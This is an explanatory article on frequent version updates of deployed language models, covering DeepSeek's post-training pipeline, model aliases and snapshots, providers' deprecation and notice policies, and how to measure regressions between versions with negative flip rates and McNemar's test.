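# Frequent version updates of deployed language models and their effects on users

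## What a model update changes, and why updates are frequent

In a model update, a company replaces the version of a language model it runs for users with another version. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek sell access to such models, and in 2026 each released new versions every few weeks or months. A company can make a new version by further training a network it already has instead of training one from scratch, and it can release the result under a new name or the old one.

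People use these models through apps such as ChatGPT, or through programs that send requests over the internet to an endpoint, which is a model offered by one provider under one name. Some of these names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version that often has a date in its name. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. In the sample code of DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*, a program requests `deepseek-chat` and receives a reply labelled `deepseek-v3.1-terminus`. Here `deepseek-chat` is the alias, and `deepseek-v3.1-terminus` is the snapshot it pointed to for a week in September 2025. When DeepSeek moves the alias, the program keeps working with no change to its code, but its replies come from a different model.

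### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pre-training, by far the largest stage, in which the network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If asked for the capital of France, it may well produce four more quiz questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

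Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mostly with two tools. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations until it reliably produces replies like those in the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. DeepSeek's variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, works on groups of answers. For each question the model writes $G$ answers, each answer $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

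$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G).$$

If four attempts at a sum earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. The two correct answers each have an advantage of +0.5 over the mean, so training makes them more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself. The developer chooses the strength of that penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, recommends a weak penalty or none for some subjects, including mathematics.

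Developers combine these tools in many orders. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. It then had the resulting model generate answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of which were reasoning problems. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning with general preferences about good answers. R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), so one pre-training run yielded two quite different products.

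By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had changed its training method again. For V3.2, it trained separate specialist models for six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, from one base checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). The specialists then generated training data for a single general model, which went through one combined round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes nearly the same pipeline for the V4 models of 2026, but replaces the combined round with on-policy distillation, in which the general model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' choice of each token.

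A developer can change any part of post-training and run it again, including the example conversations, the scoring rules, the penalty on long answers and the order of the stages. DeepSeek made V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant of V3.2, by restricting the training data to reasoning, relaxing the length penalty and adding material on mathematical proofs. A developer can restart post-training from the original base model, continue training the finished assistant, or give the base model a moderate amount of extra pre-training before post-training it.

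All of these routes take much less computing than training a new base model, though post-training has grown. DeepSeek put the full training of V3 at 2.788 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic). Post-training took about 5,000 of those hours, which is under 0.2% of the total, or about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs. That figure is somewhat too low, because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and V3 also learned its reasoning from an R1-series model that had to be built first. A year later, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much computing to post-train V3.2 as to pre-train it. The same share of V3's pre-training would be more than 266,000 GPU hours, over fifty times the 2024 figure.

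### Six versions from one base

DeepSeek publishes its weights and a fair amount about how it made them, so its 2025 releases show how frequent updates work in practice. DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows that the alias `deepseek-chat` moved through six versions in just over eleven months.

| Date | Version behind `deepseek-chat` | How DeepSeek made it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New base, then post-training |
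| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Same base, new post-training |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 839 billion more tokens on the V3 base, then post-training |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | V3.1 base, revised post-training |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 946 billion more tokens to fit a new attention mechanism, then post-training as for Terminus |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Architecture and post-training pipeline of V3.2-Exp |

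The March release is the clearest case. DeepSeek (2025) told developers that API usage was unchanged. The Chinese blogger 苏米 reported that V3-0324 used the same base as V3, with only the post-training method improved, and that anyone running the model privately had to replace only the checkpoint and one configuration file. The model's score rose from 39.6 to 59.4 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and from 59.1 to 68.4 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The AIME gain is large for an update that kept the same base. According to the change log, the model's Chinese writing style also shifted towards that of R1, which a user would notice on the first day but a mathematics score would not measure.

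V3.1 was a more extensive change. According to its model card (the fact sheet published with the weights), DeepSeek took the original V3 base and trained it on a further 630 billion tokens and then another 209 billion, including many long documents, so it could handle longer inputs. The release also merged the chat and reasoning products into one set of weights. A marker in the prompt template, the fixed text that wraps each user message, now determines whether the model reasons before it replies.

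DeepSeek released Terminus a month later, after users complained that answers mixed Chinese and English and contained stray characters. It trained the new version from the V3.1 base to reduce both problems and to make the model a better coding and search agent. Most of the scores DeepSeek published with the release rose, but a few fell. On web browsing, one of the skills DeepSeek had set out to improve, the score rose from 30.0 to 38.5 on an English test but fell from 49.2 to 45.0 on its Chinese counterpart. The model's Codeforces programming rating also fell, from 2091 to 2046.

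The next version, V3.2-Exp, came out seven days later. Its aim was nearly the opposite, to change the model's architecture while keeping its behaviour the same. Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it, and the computation it requires normally grows with the square of the text's length $L$. DeepSeek added a small component that selects $k = 2048$ earlier tokens for each new one, which reduces the main computation from order $L^2$ to order $Lk$. DeepSeek kept the training settings aligned with those of Terminus so that any difference would come from the new mechanism. The two versions received closely matched ratings on ChatbotArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. DeepSeek's news page advertised price cuts of more than 50% with the release.

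DeepSeek trained all these versions without starting again from scratch, and the extra pre-training totals about 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of what the original base model took.

### Version numbers prove nothing

DeepSeek's model names don't reliably show whether a release has a new base model or only more post-training. V3 and R1 look like separate families but share a base. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-v4-flash` with one that had the same architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". Six weeks later came V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek introduced as the smallest member of a new architecture family, although the version number had risen by only 0.1.

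With closed models, whose weights are private, outsiders usually cannot check whether two versions share a base, and labs seldom disclose it. OpenAI's *Changelog* covers the uses of GPT-6.2 Astra and its changes for programmers, but not whether it shares a base with GPT-6 Astra.

Google gives a partial lineage. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) traces that model to 3.6 Flash. But "based on" may not always mean further training of the same base. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash as the parent, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro. Flash is the faster and cheaper line, so Gemini 3 Flash is presumably a smaller network than Gemini 3 Pro and therefore cannot be the same base with extra training. The technology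 site tbreak noted that, according to the 3.8 card, the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains and stops at January 2025 in others. That would fit an older base with newer material trained on top, though it would also fit other histories.

Even an open lab can document its models poorly. DeepSeek (2026) entered "N/A" under model dependencies in its official documentation for V3.2, but the next page describes the model as V3.1-Terminus with a new attention mechanism added by continued training.

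### What else can change behind a name

A model's answer depends on its weights and on other layers, most of which belong to the serving stack, the hardware, software, numerical settings and system prompts a provider uses to run the weights. A provider can change any of these other layers without changing the weights. Such changes are easier to overlook than new weights released under an old name, as in the July update of `deepseek-v4-flash`.

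A system prompt is text that the provider places before the user's message. DeepSeek disclosed that its app used a short system prompt for V3-0324, giving the assistant's name, its maker and today's date. Because of the date, the model's input changes each day even if the user asks the same thing. The app also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.3. Programs calling the endpoint commonly left it at 1.0, which DeepSeek converted to a different value before running the model.

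Safety filters run alongside the model and check its inputs and outputs. To users, a stricter filter looks like a more cautious model. Since November 2026, developers using DeepSeek's endpoints have been able to turn on a check that reviews both inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for signs of misaligned behaviour during agent work and can stop a conversation for review.

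Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each value. DeepSeek trained V3.1 with an 8-bit format but advises people who run it themselves to keep one small set of parameters in 32 bits, probably because of how the model selects which parameters to use. V3-type models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for any one token, choosing a few sub-networks, or "experts", by score. The 32-bit parameters are small corrections to those scores. If they are rounded too coarsely, a borderline token can go to a different expert, which may change the answer even though everyone involved would still call it the same model.

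Serving software prepares inputs and runs the network. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images for both models. The fix improved image understanding, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Users rarely get such clear notice of a serving fault.

Routing determines which model receives a request. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash was released, Google began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, even when a program specified the older model by its exact name.

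### The pace in 2026

The providers' own pages give these dates for five product lines.

| Line | Releases in 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.5 (19 May), 3.6 (21 July), 3.7 (13 August), 3.8 (2 September) | 63, 23, 20 |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 June), 5.1 (1 September), 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 69 |
| GPT Astra | 6 (3 September), 6.2 (17 November) | 75 |
| GPT Sol, from version 6 | 6 (22 September), 6.1 (29 September), 6.2 (17 November) | 7, 49 |
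| DeepSeek Flash | V4 preview (24 April), V4 update (31 July), V4.1 (10 September), V4.1 update (17 October) | 98, 41, 37 |

Two of the Claude release dates, 9 June for Fable 5 and 9 November for Fable 5.2, are inferred. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Fable 5.1 to 1 September 2026, and Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to keep that version until at least 1 September 2027, exactly a year later. The inferred dates assume the same one-year gap between release and the promised date for the other two versions.

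Deployed models also change more often than numbered releases suggest. OpenAI keeps an alias called `chat-latest` for the model currently in ChatGPT, and it repointed that alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November without giving any of the four updates its own version number.

### Why providers update so often

Providers advertise better capability as the reason for updates, and nearly every announcement leads with coding, agent work (long tasks that the model carries out with tools) or benchmark scores. Since post-training alone can produce gains like those of V3-0324, providers have little reason to hold back an improvement until the next base model is ready. They also update models in response to complaints. Terminus addressed one about mixed languages, and Google presented Gemini 3.6 Flash as a fix for developers' complaints that its predecessor was too wordy.

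Providers discuss safety in more general terms. Anthropic says it retires older models "as safer and more capable models launch". It is harder to find an individual release that a provider presents as a safety fix. OpenAI's log entry for GPT-6 Astra describes the misalignment monitor, but lists it among the changes that customers should consider when they migrate. Otherwise, the OpenAI and Google entries for the versions in the table cover performance, price and features. These updates may still include safety work, but a customer would learn little about it from the logs.

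Cost is easier to document as a reason for updates. OpenAI marketed GPT-6.1 Sol for complex work at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra. Google priced Gemini 3.6 Flash below 3.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash shortened the model's outputs, which saves customers money because they pay by the token. But companies can also cut prices without releasing a new version, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

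Computing capacity explains why companies retire old versions as well as why they release new ones. Each version they offer needs its own copies of the weights in the memory of scarce chips. One copy of a model the size of V3 takes about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, not counting the memory needed to process users' requests. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the capacity for new releases. In September 2026 Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users on similar grounds. Training also needs these chips. In July, Anthropic dropped a plan to withdraw Fable 5 from its more expensive subscriptions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) attributed the original plan to worries about capacity and wondered whether the company would now have to cut back on training to serve the model.

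Competition may also be a factor in frequent updates, though the official reasons do not mention it. Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra came out on 1, 2 and 3 September respectively, which is probably not a coincidence. Whether users benefit from this pace is a separate question.

### An update is not a model learning from its user

In the products described here, the model's weights stay fixed between updates, although many people assume that a chatbot learns from users as they talk. The apparent learning usually comes from stored text. Claude's memory feature, for instance, keeps a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete, and the software adds the relevant notes to the model's input. Fable 5's weights also stay fixed when it updates its own notes, which Anthropic reports it uses to improve its work on long tasks.

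User conversations can still affect the weights, but more slowly. According to DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2, a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs in its later training may derive from user input, after the company has removed identifying details. Anything the model learns this way appears in a later version, for all users. They can't undo such a change in a settings menu, as they can delete an entry they dislike from Claude's memory.

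## Choosing a version name and knowing when it will stop working

When a provider releases a new version, a program may switch to it the same day, a year later, or only after someone edits its code, depending mainly on the model name in the program's requests. Providers offer dated snapshots, undated version names, "latest" aliases and preview models, and make different promises about each.

### What providers promise for each kind of name

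A dated snapshot such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` gives a developer the most control. A developer who requests that exact name, which is called pinning, gets new weights only by asking for them. Pinning does not protect against changes in the serving stack, such as a new bug in the software that runs the model.

Undated version names, such as `gpt-5` or `gemini-3.8-flash`, are harder to interpret because each provider treats them differently. OpenAI has kept two dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, so `gpt-4o` could point to either. An undated name can also point to one of several model sizes. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and made `gpt-5.6` an alias for Sol.

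Anthropic treats `claude-sonnet-4-5` as a second name for `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic has listed its new models only under undated names. It does not say on its deprecations page whether it could point one of these names to different weights.

An undated name with a version number usually stops working when its snapshot does, rather than switching to the next version. For example, OpenAI will shut down both `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and `gpt-5` on 11 December 2026. This is easy to get wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the company was retiring only the dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini or the whole family. According to the current deprecations page, it is retiring both names.

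A "latest" alias is meant to switch to newer models. Google changes the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` with each new release in that line, which can be a stable, preview or experimental model. On 21 January 2026 Google pointed the alias to `gemini-3-flash-preview`, so programs that used the alias ran on a preview model. On 19 May Google moved it to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's release notes list three more Flash releases by early September, but don't show whether the alias moved to any of them.

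OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows a model in ChatGPT, but OpenAI has changed which one. OpenAI described it as the latest "Instant" model in June 2026 and as the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers in August. By October the description also covered Business and Enterprise customers. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production (live applications) and suggests `chat-latest` for trying out improvements.

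Preview and experimental models come with the weakest promises. OpenAI may retire preview models with notice "such as 2 weeks" and advises against building critical products on them unless the customer can switch models quickly. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. It permits their use in production but often limits how many requests a customer can send. Google does not promise any stability for experimental models.

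### Notice periods and what happens at the end

Google sells Gemini models through two services with different rules. Individual developers mostly use the Gemini API, and larger companies often use Google Cloud. As of May 2026, Google promised on Google Cloud's *model versions* page to announce a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version was out. It blocks new access a month before that date. After the retirement date, requests typically return a 404 ("not found") error.

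Microsoft Azure, which sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, has a third arrangement. A customer creates a "deployment", gives it a name and ties it to a version of a model. The customer's program then requests the deployment, so Microsoft can change the version without any change to the name in the code. Microsoft's documentation in 2025 gave customers a choice of three upgrade policies for each deployment:

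- With `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable`, Azure upgrades the deployment after Microsoft chooses a new default version.
- With `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, Azure keeps the current version until it retires, and only then upgrades the deployment.
- With `NoAutoUpgrade`, Azure never upgrades the deployment, which stops working when its version retires.

The Azure row below reflects those 2025 documents.

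| Service | Names a program can request | Minimum notice | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, undated names, aliases such as `chat-latest` | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | Dated names for models up to 2025, undated names since February 2026 | 60 days | Requests fail with a 404 error |
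| Gemini API | Undated "stable" names, previews, "latest" aliases, experimental models | 2 weeks for previews; none stated on the models page for stable names | Rerouting to another model, or shutdown |
| Google Cloud | Stable names and auto-updated aliases | No fixed period; new access ends one month before | Requests typically fail with a 404 error |
| Microsoft Azure | The customer's own deployment name | 60 days; 30 for previews | Automatic upgrade or failure, as the customer chose |

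The providers also use the same words for different events. OpenAI and Anthropic call a model deprecated when it still works but its end has been announced. GitHub (2026), which offers several companies' models in its coding assistant Copilot, uses "deprecation date" for the day it removes a model. When Google announced on 8 October 2026 that Gemini 3.7 Flash was deprecated, it had already started sending that model's requests elsewhere. Google also recorded that it had "shut down" Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March, but the name still worked and pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

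Some published shutdown dates are only the earliest possible dates. Anthropic gives each active model a date before which it will not retire it. Claude Haiku 4.5's date, 15 October 2026, has passed, and Anthropic still lists the model as active. Google has done something similar. When user mijoharas on the programming forum Hacker News took a listed shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 to be a deprecation, another user quoted Google's note that such dates are the earliest possible ones.

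### How long versions last

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, deprecated it on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November 2026. It was available for 427 days, which is in the middle of the range for recent models. In the table, the lifetimes of OpenAI's numbered models start from the date in the snapshot's name. End dates after 5 December 2026 are announced dates.

| Model | Start | End or rerouting | Days |
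|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August snapshot | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 640 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
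| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 63 |
| `chat-latest`, August model | 6 August 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 |
| `chat-latest`, October model | 7 October 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 48 |

Part of the apparent sharp fall in model lifetimes is an artefact, because a model released in 2026 can appear in the table only if it already has an end date. The long-lived models of 2026 are therefore missing. Anthropic's lifetimes have been fairly steady at a year or slightly more, but Google's recent models have had shorter ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's "stable" name kept pointing to the same model for about as long as `chat-latest`, which OpenAI tells developers to expect to change.

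### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got half the promised notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, giving users three months' notice.

On its deprecations page, OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice. Its policy allows a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires one, but the entries for these models mention neither. The three-month rule for specialised variants doesn't seem to apply either, because OpenAI's examples are chat, Codex (programming) and deep research models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were general-purpose.

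OpenAI's other announcements that month are evidence against another possible explanation, a general move to shorter notice. On 1 October, less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 nano the full six months. It also gave six months to GPT-5.3-Codex and to the older image models listed in its *Deprecations*, though its rules required only three. Notice for the image models came on 2 June, for removal on 1 December. So OpenAI usually keeps its promise and sometimes gives more notice than it has to, which makes the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 decision harder to explain.

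On 30 October a developer complained on OpenAI's forum about a shutdown "without required notice". By late November the thread had about 200 views and no replies.

OpenAI's older speech models may be a second case. OpenAI gave 97 days' notice for `tts-1` and related models, from 1 October to 6 January. It is unclear whether they count as specialised variants, since `tts-1` is not obviously a variant of another model. In another forum thread, which has more than 1,000 views, a user pointed out that OpenAI had emailed customers about this shutdown without listing it on the deprecations page. The page now lists it.

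### Google's stable names can change models

Google tells developers that stable models "usually don't change" and that most production applications should use one. In July 2026, Google gave `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name. On 8 October, the day it rerouted `gemini-3.7-flash`, it also began sending requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to Gemini 3.6 Flash. By then, Google had changed its example to `gemini-3.6-flash`.

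Google's release notes contain no warning of either change before the day it happened. Google may have emailed customers, but someone who followed only the notes would have had no time to test the replacement. Google had advertised an introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash until 31 December but withdrew the model 84 days before the offer was due to end. Developers who had followed Google's advice on 1 June to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash with `gemini-3.5-flash` got about four months of use from the new name.

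More reroutings followed, with more notice. According to a 2 November entry in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that copies Google's announcements, Google would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December and charge the newer models' prices. Only 45 days before that entry, Google had said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice".

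A program can still fail when Google reroutes its requests to a new model instead of returning an error. In this case, Google listed several changes that could break existing code. The new models no longer accept sampling settings such as temperature, and they replace the setting that limited how much the model reasons with a different one. They also reject requests in which the developer has written the opening of the model's reply.

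Google will send all requests for `gemini-4-argon` to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to its 1 December entry as reproduced by Releasebot. Google gave 14 days' notice of the change, and had made Argon generally available only in October. The two models accept the same requests, so existing programs should keep running, and the price per token is the same. But Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, which raises both the bill and the waiting time. It advises developers to check their limits on output length and how long their programs wait for a reply.

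Carbon had been open to the public for only three weeks by then. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its release to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The next morning, the programmer paddo began testing it on repairs to a real codebase, and later reported the results in *Two Hours of Carbon* (2026). Carbon produced 17 clean runs out of 20, one more than Argon, which is too small a difference to mean much. It took about 30 minutes per fix and wrote more tokens than any other model paddo had tested. Four simultaneous sessions used up the quota of a $99.99 subscription in about two hours, and four runs stopped partway through a fix.

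This is one developer's test, but it shows how the same task can cost more on one model than on another with the same price per token. Both models have cost $20 per million output tokens since 1 December, up from $10. If a task takes 10,000 output tokens on Argon and 15,000 on Carbon, its output cost rises from $0.10 in November to $0.20 now, and to $0.30 once Google reroutes the request to Carbon, without any change by the developer.

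Google has also given short notice for previews. On 26 February 2026, it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March. That was 11 days' notice, less than the two weeks it had promised on its models page in July.

### How the promises have weakened

Anthropic used to promise much more notice than it does now. In autumn 2024, it promised at least six months' notice before retiring a publicly released model. When it launched a model, it also set a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year ahead. The one exception was the Claude 1 family, which got 60 days' notice because few customers still used it.

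By October 2025, Anthropic had made 60 days' notice of retirement the rule for every public model. It had also replaced "guaranteed" with "not sooner than" in a column headed "Tentative Retirement Date". The new wording may make little difference to customers, since both versions rule out retirement before the listed date, but it sounds less like a commitment.

Judging by the retirements, the change appears to have come in the summer of 2025. Anthropic gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 on 30 June 2025, 76 days for the Claude Sonnet 3.5 models on 13 August, and 114 days for Claude Sonnet 3.7 that autumn. Every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days, so it now makes sense for customers to plan on the minimum.

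Anthropic applied the shorter notice period to models it had released under the longer one. The 2024 page listed the first Sonnet 3.5 model and promised six months' notice, but a developer who chose the model partly for that promise got less than half that time. A provider can change the notice period during a model's life, and the policy that applies is the one in force when the provider decides to retire the model.

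Retirement dates can also change. In October 2025, Anthropic listed the retirement date of the Sonnet 3.5 models as 29 October in one table and 22 October in another on the same page. It now lists 28 October. A week's difference matters little with six months' notice, but it matters more with 76 days' notice.

In July 2026, Google promised to email developers two weeks before any change to the model behind a "latest" alias. By October, it promised this only for "breaking changes", a term it does not define on the page. Programmers normally use the term for a change that makes existing code fail. Switching to a model that accepts the same requests but writes longer answers, refuses more often or makes different mistakes would probably not count as one.

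OpenAI has made retirement dates easier to track by adding an optional `shutdown_date` field for each model in the list that programs can request. Developers had asked for this on the forum earlier in the year. The field helps with known dates, but it would not have given GPT-4o users more than the three months' notice they received.

### Buying a model through another company

A company that offers another company's model may decide when its own customers lose it. GitHub announced on 31 July 2026 that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Copilot on 1 September. Anthropic did not deprecate the model until 30 September, and Copilot users lost it three months before Anthropic's direct customers did. GitHub also dropped Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has promised to keep until at least 5 February 2027, and kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for individual subscribers on annual plans.

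A model's retirement date can also depend on which cloud service provides it. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to Claude models on Microsoft Foundry and on the versions of Amazon's and Google's services that Anthropic runs. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but it tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves rather than rely on an email.

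Even Google's two services can differ. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for the weeks around 8 October mention no rerouting of Gemini 3.7 Flash. In September, Google Cloud postponed the shutdown of one image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, by more than five months, to March 2027. Someone who needs a fixed Gemini version may therefore do better on Google Cloud, but its model names can be ambiguous. Google Cloud listed `gemini-2.5-pro` both as a stable version and as an alias that moves to new stable versions automatically, so a developer can't tell from the name alone which one a program is requesting.

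### When to pin and when to use an alias

A developer should pin a version if a changed answer could do damage before anyone notices. This applies to most programs that pass a model's output straight to other software, such as one that reads invoices and enters the amounts into accounts, and to research that compares results over time. An alias is reasonable when a person reads each answer and can cope with a change, as with a tool for brainstorming or first drafts.

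A developer who pins an Anthropic model has to move to a new version about once a year, and goes without improvements and cheaper models in the meantime. A team that needs three months to test and approve a replacement should plan from the "not sooner than" date, because the 60-day notice is too short. For example, Anthropic could give notice on 7 December 2026 and retire Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2027. Someone choosing a model in early December would be much safer with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has promised to keep until at least 9 November 2027.

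A developer who uses an alias avoids these migrations but has to keep testing. OpenAI changed the model behind `chat-latest` at intervals of 43, 62 and 48 days between June and November 2026. Each time, a developer who cared about the results would have had to rerun the tests after users were already getting the new model. If the new model did worse, the developer could return to the old one only if OpenAI also offered it under a fixed name. Many teams could sensibly pin the version their users rely on and run the alias alongside it to see early how newer models behave.

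It is better to treat a stable name on the Gemini API as an alias that moves to a new version less often. A program that uses one needs the same repeated tests as one that uses any other alias, and a spending limit in case the new version writes longer responses. The surest way to get a version that no provider can withdraw is to download open weights, such as DeepSeek's, and run them on rented or owned machines. OpenAI also sells some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, though not for every model.

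A developer who pins a version should decide in advance what the program will do when that version is retired. If a wrong answer would do more harm than an outage, the program should stop, as it does by default with OpenAI and Anthropic and under Azure's `NoAutoUpgrade` policy. If an outage would be worse, the developer can choose `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` on Azure, or have the program switch to a second, already tested model when the first one fails.

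## Measuring the difference between two versions

Developers testing a replacement model usually look first at its average score, the share of test items it gets right. If the new version gets 50 more items right than the old one, it may have fixed 50 errors and introduced none, or fixed 500 and introduced 450. The average rises equally in both cases, but the second update causes far more trouble for people who relied on the old version's correct answers.

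### Positive and negative flips

A negative flip is a test item the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) showed that flips occur in image classifiers even when average accuracy doesn't change. The study compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both copies scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures, so replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2% of them.

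Researchers calculate the negative flip rate (NFR) in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips, $n_-$, by the number of all test items, $N$. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of items the old version got right:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_-}{N}, \qquad \text{NFR}_{\text{old right}} = \frac{n_-}{n_{\text{old right}}}.$$

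Suppose that out of 1,000 items the old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 60 negative flips are 6% of all items, an estimate of how much of the workload will newly fail. They are also 7.5% of the items the old version got right, an estimate of the chance that a case that works today will stop working. A worried customer probably wants to know the second figure.

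The two rates are close here because the old version was right most of the time, but they can be far apart on harder tests. Sheng and Lu compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and counted 365 negative flips. That is 12.2% of all the questions but 29.3% of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, so a published flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing which total it was divided by.

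Yan and colleagues also compare the negative flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. In the example, the old version is right 80% of the time and the new one is wrong 15% of the time, so unrelated mistakes would produce negative flips on 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of items. The actual rate is 6%, or half the expected rate. This ratio makes it easier to compare updates on tests of different difficulty.

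### Testing whether the average really changed

The new version in the example gained five points, which could in principle be luck. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks this using only the flips. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ negative flips and $c$ positive ones, the test statistic is

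$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-110)^2}{60+110} \approx 14.7.$$

Equally accurate versions would give a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 14.7 or more about once in 8,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the gain. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious form of the test, which subtracts 1 from the gap between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it. That gives 14.1 here and leads to the same conclusion. With fewer than about 25 flips, an exact calculation of the coin-toss odds is safer than either formula.

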